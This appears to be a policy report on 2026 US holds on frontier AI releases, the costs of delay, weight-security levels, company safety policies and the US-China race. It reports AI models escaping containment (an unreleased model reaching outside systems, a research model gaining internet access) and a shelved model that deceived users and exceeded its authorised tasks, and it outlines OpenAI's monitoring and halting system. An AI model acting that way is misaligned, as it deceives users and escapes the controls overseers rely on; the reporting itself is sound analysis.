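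Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how large the risk of the models reaching people who should not have them had been, or what had reduced it. The administration also did not explain why Fable 5 had to wait longer than Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A likely reason is that Mythos 5 went to known organisations and Fable 5 to anyone with an account. The threshold for GPT-5.6 was no clearer. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI rated it below the most serious level on its scale of hacking risk.

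### The argument over the process

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the government's actions had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would start to hurt companies' profits. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and hiring too few experts, and said they were now deciding by an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 29 June 2026). His description was fairly accurate that week, when the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were unavailable to the public. His forecast was too gloomy, because both models were on general sale by 9 July and older models had stayed on sale throughout.

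The objection to one-off licences from Paul Lekas, the trade association official, still applied after the restrictions ended, because a developer that cannot predict whether it will need permission must plan every launch as though it might. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, made the related complaint at Kessler's hearing that officials now make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said that the law did not require such a review.

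Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. This argument is strong because Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

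Kessler defended the action partly as a deterrent. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme in the June executive order, which lets officials examine a model up to 30 days before release. The threat probably makes developers more willing to submit models early, when a fix disrupts nobody, but it also creates the uncertainty that Lekas complained about. The government can fairly add that its action was brief and reversible, whereas a serious cyberattack might have lasted longer and done irreversible damage.

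### Who lost access, and what they lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey emphasise the businesses and government users in allied countries that lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. Companies' continuity plans covered failures that a supplier could repair, but here the law forbade the supplier to restore the service. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it heavily, but a recall after a year would do far more harm.

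Some users of Mythos 5 waited longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access for some American organisations but was still negotiating it for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Those partners use the model to defend software, so the delay may have made some systems less safe.

In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic listed the June restrictions as a risk and warned that similar action could cause "significant reputational harm", but it put no figure on its losses. It also mentioned possible "material revenue losses", but only after describing a separate dispute with the Pentagon, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

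The closest thing to an estimate is a forecast, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The restrictions did not change its prediction that Anthropic would earn about $93 billion a year by May 2027. However, the low end of its forecast for the company's market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, roughly four weeks before the forecast's central date, so the episode did not obviously delay the sale. These figures are one forecaster's judgments and do not measure what Anthropic lost.

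### Illustration: revenue during an 18-day hold

Suppose that a model would bring in $10 billion a year. For scale, Anthropic's revenue from all its products was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If the government holds the model back for 18 days and customers buy nothing instead, the developer misses

$10 billion × 18/365 ≈ $493 million.

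Most customers would probably use an older model in the meantime. If 80% of the spending moves to one, the developer loses only the remaining 20%, or about $99 million. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's 13-day wait would cost $356 million if no spending moved to an older model, or $71 million if 80% did.

The lower figures assume that customers pay as much for the older model as they would have for the new one. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (word fragments) for Fable 5 and half that for its Opus models. If the 80% bought the same number of tokens at half the price, the 18-day loss would rise to about $296 million. Monthly subscriptions would reduce this loss, because subscribers keep paying unless they cancel. Lost profit would also be smaller than lost sales, since the developer can use the idle chips to serve other customers or do research.

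Lost trust could cost more than the hold. If the episode permanently drives away 1% of the model's business, the developer loses $100 million every year. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the order undercut the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad. He told Axios that the order showed the government was willing to remove the best models from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers, including Chinese developers whose published weights no government can recall. Customers certainly have a motive to spread their risk, but it is much harder to establish how many have moved because of the June order, since cheap Chinese models were already attracting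 customers.

### Illustration: 30 and 90 days of progress

A developer also fears falling behind. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. Over a period of *d* days they would therefore grow by

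2<sup>*d*/109.5</sup> − 1,

which is about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90 days.

These percentages would measure a developer's loss only if all its work stopped. When the government holds back a release, researchers keep training the next model and can use the finished one to write code and run experiments. The company misses only the progress that depends on having customers, such as improvements made by learning how people use or misuse the model, or by spending revenue on more computing power. The share of progress that depends on release is unknown. The right-hand column of the table uses an assumed share of one-tenth.

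| Length of hold | Progress missed if all work stops | Progress missed if one-tenth depends on release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 12% | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 21% | 1.9% |
| 90 days | 77% | 5.9% |

The June order was harsher than an ordinary hold on release because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. For two weeks, until the letter of 26 June restored their access to Mythos 5, the order restricted some of the company's internal work as well as its sales. The request to OpenAI, by contrast, concerned which customers could have GPT-5.6. Restricting staff access could hurt a developer that uses its own models to build the next ones more than a somewhat longer wait before launch would.

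A hold also shortens how long a new model is the best on the market. A developer 60 days ahead of its nearest rival loses half of that lead to a 30-day hold, even if its research never slows. It loses less if the government holds its rival back too. In late June both Anthropic and OpenAI were waiting, so neither could gain much at the other's expense, and any advantage went to developers that the government had not held back.

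### Late launches in the European Union

Europeans have often waited months for AI products, mostly because of laws that are not about AI. The table shows four well-known products that reached the EU late in 2025.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Law that the company or regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law (GDPR) |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law (Digital Markets Act) |
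| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition law (Digital Markets Act) |

Meta planned to bring its chatbot to Europe in the summer of 2024 but called off the launch after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its delays on the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest technology platforms to open their products to competitors. It argued that it needed extra time to make its features work with other companies' devices without exposing users' data. Apple has called for the law's repeal, so it has a reason to describe the effects as severe.

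The AI Act can explain little of this. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after the first three products had arrived, and Apple blamed a different law for the fourth. A company might still have delayed a launch because it expected the Act to cause trouble. Sora is the most plausible example, but OpenAI also kept it out of Britain and Switzerland at first, where the Act does not apply.

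Some products never reach the EU. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its licence did not allow people and companies based there to use the models' image-reading abilities directly. Meta had placed a similar restriction on Llama 3 because of privacy rules, and changing the AI Act would not remove that obstacle.

A long delay in one region can cost more than a short one everywhere. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the sales of the $10 billion model, a five-month delay there would cost up to $833 million, compared with $493 million for 18 days worldwide. But the companies in the table could plan for a European delay and sell elsewhere, whereas Anthropic had only hours to withdraw a model its customers were already using. Fable 5 was also unavailable in Europe during those 18 days, on American orders. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and a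 reason for the EU to build its own AI.

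## How do companies trade speed against security in their own work?

The government imposed the holds of June 2026, but developers also slow themselves down to keep their models secure. In August and September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its strongest models twice, for about 25 days in all. Such pauses are rare, and most of the slowdown comes from everyday measures that make researchers wait for approval, use restricted software or work without the internet. Few public figures show how large the slowdown is. The most useful one covers only monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A developer that takes such measures while its rivals do not may fall behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies that let them do less if others do less.

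### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating the protection of model weights runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND (2024) set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
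| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby, integrity tests for staff |
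| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a capable state can hold dozens of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an attack developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it too. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each level: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. But legitimate users also have to pass through each extra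 layer.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, developing it might take five years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to multipliercg's newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure computing clusters.

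Companies do not publish which of RAND's security levels (SLs) they have reached. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers had just finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If this one speaker's guess is right, most developers were not yet well protected against their own employees, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

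The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. A developer that wants to postpone one of these measures can therefore find a respectable expert who considers it unnecessary.

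### How protection slows research

When security is weak, a researcher who wants to know why a model fails at some task can copy the weights to a convenient machine, open them with any tool, and perhaps have a first answer the same afternoon. At SL3, the researcher can reach the weights only through software that allows a few simple operations. If the experiment needs another operation, an engineer has to add it and a security team has to review the new code. Sensitive operations also need a second person's approval. A single wait of a few hours matters little, but researchers often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last, so the waits add up.

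Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. To get around this dispute, RAND proposes building better restricted software that lets many people use a model without being able to copy it. This takes more engineering at the start but reduces waiting afterwards.

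Capping outgoing data works because model weights are much larger than text. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a research group generates a billion tokens a day, or about 4 gigabytes of text. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day wouldn't affect that work, but a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights. However, exporting 500 gigabytes of records of the model's internal activity would take a researcher 50 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such caps would barely affect legitimate use or severely harm it. Both sides could be right about different kinds of research.

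Isolated networks affect nearly everything a researcher does. A programmer on one cannot download a software library or look up an error message on the same machine. At SL4 the company must approve each program in advance, and at SL5 it should use only software it wrote or obtained from an extremely reliable source. At SL5 engineers also may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault, so some breakdowns will last longer.

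Isolation also interferes with training when a model learns by running code and using online tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a security incident that summer, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

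Vetting slows hiring and can exclude people. Mitch and colleagues considered extending government security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, but only US citizens can hold them, and many of the field's best researchers were born abroad. The clearance agency also already had a large backlog. A lighter check, in which the government screens names and returns a pass or fail, could cover foreigners and would take less work. But it might flag innocent people because of outdated records, and it would miss an employee who is careless or short of money. The main evidence that screening catches anyone comes from the chemical industry, where a similar programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to plants.

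Monitoring is the only measure here with a published figure for its overhead. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that use little computing and inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing to examine what the model did and the reasoning it left behind. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, teams are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system takes roughly 20% of the inference computing (computing used to run a model rather than adjust its weights) that OpenAI monitors.

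If computing power is fixed, a 20% overhead reduces useful work by about 17% (to 1/1.2 of its previous level). If only half of the useful work needs monitoring, the average overhead is 10% and the loss is about 9%. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between jobs. The overhead figure also excludes engineers' time and the hours jobs are stopped after false alarms, so the total burden of the security programme must be higher.

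### What developers found hard, and the help they wanted

For their 2025 governance study, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March of that year. They asked which of RAND's controls were "pain points" for developers and where the government could help most. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking office. The answers are good evidence that certain problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

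Mitch and colleagues organised their findings by how the government could help and did not rank the controls by difficulty, but another part of their study suggests which ones are hard. They compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and found several critical measures that none of the five spelled out. These included monitoring how people and programs use the weights, staging attempts to steal the company's own weights, and vetting investors. A developer that wants one of these controls has to design its own version and then has trouble convincing an outsider that it is good enough.

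Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is processing them. It is a promising control, but companies cannot yet buy it ready to use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, and some newer AI chips include it. But as of 2025 nobody had run it at the scale of frontier training, and the largest data centres will soon hold millions of chips. Anthropic asked the US government to develop technical standards for it.

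Developers also wanted better intelligence from the government. One industry interviewee complained that it shared too much technical detail that companies could get themselves and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to spend. Interviewees also found some of the information irrelevant or impossible to act on, and were confused by the number of agencies they had to deal with. Anthropic had asked for regular classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies and for faster security clearances. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single agency as the main contact.

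The government could also attack a developer's systems to test them. Its testers can use classified reports to imitate foreign states, and they can test for longer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. Companies may hesitate because the testers might see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with open exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack and learn from it. CISA had fewer people for such work after the government cut its testing staff in early 2025.

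Most of this help would make security cheaper but not mandatory. It would do less for a developer that mainly worries about a rival moving faster.

### Why a developer may underinvest when its rivals do

Suppose that strong security costs a developer $50 million and prevents an expected $100 million in losses from theft, which makes it a good investment on its own. But suppose security also slows research, so a developer that invests alone loses $300 million in sales to a rival that does not. The table shows what the developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with neither company investing.

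| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer invests** | +50 | −250 |
| **Developer does not invest** | +300 | 0 |

The developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by not investing, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with nothing, although each would be $50 million better off if both invested.

The dilemma disappears if the lost sales fall below $50 million, because the investment then pays for itself whatever the rival does. This may explain why many companies already use the cheaper controls, as experts believe they do. Two-step login hardly slows anyone, but an isolated network might delay work by months, so a developer will be reluctant to adopt one unless its rivals do too.

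A common standard can help only if each company trusts that the others meet it. Mitch and colleagues point to the payment card industry, where widespread fraud led companies to write their own security standard for everyone who handles card data. Card companies had an advantage over AI developers because others in the payment system could see the losses a careless shop caused, while the theft of a model may leave no trace.

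Even a developer that cares only about public safety has a reason to look at what its rivals do. Suppose that two companies hold equally dangerous models and that a foreign state has a 90% chance of stealing each one. Strong security would cut that chance to 10%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the state gets at least one model is:

- 99% if neither company is secure (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)
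- 91% if one is secure (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)
- 19% if both are secure (1 − 0.9 × 0.9)

The first company to invest lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, and the second by 72. A developer can therefore honestly argue that protecting its own model does little good while a rival's equally capable model is unprotected. The argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead, because a thief could not get comparable capabilities by stealing a rival's model. Theft of the leading model would also hand over the developer's lead.

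### What the companies' policies promise

Since 2023 many developers have published policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Most rely on capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Once tests show that a model is near a threshold, the company must strengthen the model's protection.

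The table compares the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force at the end of 2025.

| Policy | Security promised | Effect of rivals' conduct | Who may relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Protection against criminals and other non-state attackers once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its members |
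| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Security controls for models at the "High" threshold, and further safeguards during development at "Critical" | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, overseen by a committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 | Recommended levels based on RAND's scale, from SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for automating AI research | May depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures | Internal governance councils |

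OpenAI set the most conditions on using its clause about rivals. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said it would openly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, saying they do much less good if only one company adopts them.

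The calculation with two equally dangerous models supports that reasoning, but these clauses could start a chain in which one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival did, and a third then cites both. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the rival's model is dangerous and whether that model's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI's most useful condition is that it must announce a change, which lets outsiders dispute its judgment.

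None of the three companies needs an outsider's permission to relax its policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. Anthropic gives more say to people who do not run the business, but its board still decides.

In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic presented this as a clarification of scope. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called it a weakening, because many employees could work with systems that process the weights. RAND's scale partly supports his view, since SL3 includes protection against insiders.

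Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped its pledge to stop training a more capable model whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors continued. Anthropic also cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 was not achievable without help from national security agencies.

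Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change understandable but worrying. He warned that without firm limits, danger could build up gradually without ever triggering an alarm. The old pledge had a weakness, because a company under pressure might have reinterpreted a promise it could not keep. But employees and outsiders can hold a company to a fixed limit because it is definite, and a condition about leading the race is much harder for them to check.

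In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal duties. It applies to models that fall under the EU AI Act and uses the law's thresholds for training computation. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds, for practices that go beyond what the law requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models had become dangerous to train and test as well as to release.

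### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under internal security testing reached systems outside the company. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can invent and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards while Astra was still in development. OpenAI slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

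On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI considers this training especially risky because it can give a very capable model access to tools and networks. During the pause, the company strengthened its research systems, tested them by attacking them and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work.

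Despite the slowdown, OpenAI had released Astra to customers as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after the announcement about its hacking ability.

The second pause was broader and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI conceded that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability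 brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

In the same week, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived users more and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the decision probably hurt OpenAI much less than having no product to sell would have, though it gave up whatever advantage the October model would have brought.

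By November the emergency measures had become routine. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reported. Staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these stricter requirements are slowing its releases but has not said by how much.

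At METR's estimated rate of progress, a complete stop of 14 days would forgo about 9% growth in time horizon, and one of 11 days about 7%. These are upper limits for the loss from the pauses, because OpenAI's researchers could still do other work. Even so, OpenAI delayed its own most important training for nearly twice as long as the government's testing had delayed GPT-5.6's public release in June.

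Security may not have been the only reason for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, and some employees had resigned. A company with these problems gives up less by pausing than it otherwise would. But a shortage of computing power would not explain why OpenAI shelved a model it had already trained.

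OpenAI does not want to keep holding back alone. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking models past each agreed threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI described its own pause as harmful to its competitive position and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

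## Does lighter regulation make a country more secure?

Whether lighter regulation makes a country more secure depends on the rule. OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can fall behind also applies to countries, because a government that restrains its AI companies may let a rival country catch up. Avoiding a long mandatory pause in development would help the United States stay ahead of China, but if model weights are poorly protected, a single theft could erase that lead. Routine testing and paperwork take too little time to affect the lead much.

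### The case for lighter rules

In the purpose section of the June 2026 executive order, the White House attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The security argument for lighter regulation is that rules take up researchers' time and delay the release of finished models, which lets a foreign rival narrow the gap. AI can find software flaws, sift intelligence and help plan military operations, so a country that falls behind becomes easier to attack and less able to deter an attack. The loss could be permanent if AI speeds up the building of better AI, because the new leader would then keep pulling ahead.

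Scholars outside government have supplied much of this reasoning. Abiri, who opposes it, cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the claim that an early leader's advantages compound until nobody can catch up. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued decades ago that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, since the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that slowing down to make safety discoveries is unfair to the country that does it, because the discoveries spread to everyone and its competitor benefits without slowing down.

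Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, worries more about political power than about speed. A developer earns nothing from a new model before its release, so a government that must approve each release can demand almost anything in return. Loesel points to China, where a registry of algorithms began as a light requirement in 2022 and gradually became a licensing system. Regulators there now withhold approval until they are satisfied with a model's safety and its ideology. Events soon gave this warning some support. The June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's newest models.

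Loesel's example also weakens the claim that foreign rivals do not wait. China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, and Abiri cites analysts who thought the rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. But the Chinese government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, apparently to help its industry. The rules also cover only services for the public, so they delay consumer launches more than research or military work.

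Even Loesel accepts some delay. The essay endorses a proposal for developers to share models with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a few weeks before release, as long as sharing is voluntary.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "regulation sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and deal with the risks later. In Abiri's view, the plan makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

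- **Durable lead:** a temporary burst of speed from deregulation produces a long-lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- **Low drag:** rules slow development enough to matter in the race. The name is confusing, because people who hold this assumption think that regulation causes a lot of drag.
- **Net strategic benefit:** reaching the frontier first brings security advantages that outweigh the new dangers of fast, lightly governed deployment.

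Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if a country used it to secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence.

### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. China narrowed these gaps with about a tenth of America's AI computing power and $9.3 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

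Falling costs explain part of the convergence. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Knowledge also spreads quickly as developers publish models openly and researchers change jobs.

These measurements are old and probably understate the gap. Votes on everyday answers are a poor measure of hacking ability. Two models that answer nearly every test question correctly will look equal even if one is much better at harder work. American developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so public comparisons leave those out.

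Later evidence suggests that China did not catch up as fast as the early figures implied. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year. In October 2026 the best Chinese models still trailed by around 3% on test scores, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The state-owned newspaper called this the smallest gap on record, but Abiri's figure for early 2025 was smaller, so the two probably come from different measures. Measured in time, the best Chinese models were some months behind in late 2026.

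Abiri is probably right that leads last months rather than decades, but a lead of a few months matters more now than it did when Abiri gathered this evidence. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a developer six months ahead has models that can complete tasks about three times as long as its rivals' models can.

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in performance. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the working chips in one of China's largest AI data centres are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the Chinese data centre's cooling units in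 satellite images to work out how much power its computers could draw. They judged which chips it held from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time.

Horinger is only one site, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans a larger installation in the same region, with at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

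Chip production is the main obstacle. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates a larger gap, with Huawei still below half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. These estimates are hard to reconcile, though growth in Nvidia's own production may explain part of the difference. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is especially scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

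Much of this advantage depends on regulation. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Abiri doubts that the controls work for long, because scarcity pushes Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among those affected, but those companies may still produce far too few chips.

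### The distillation dispute

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones with far fewer chips, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

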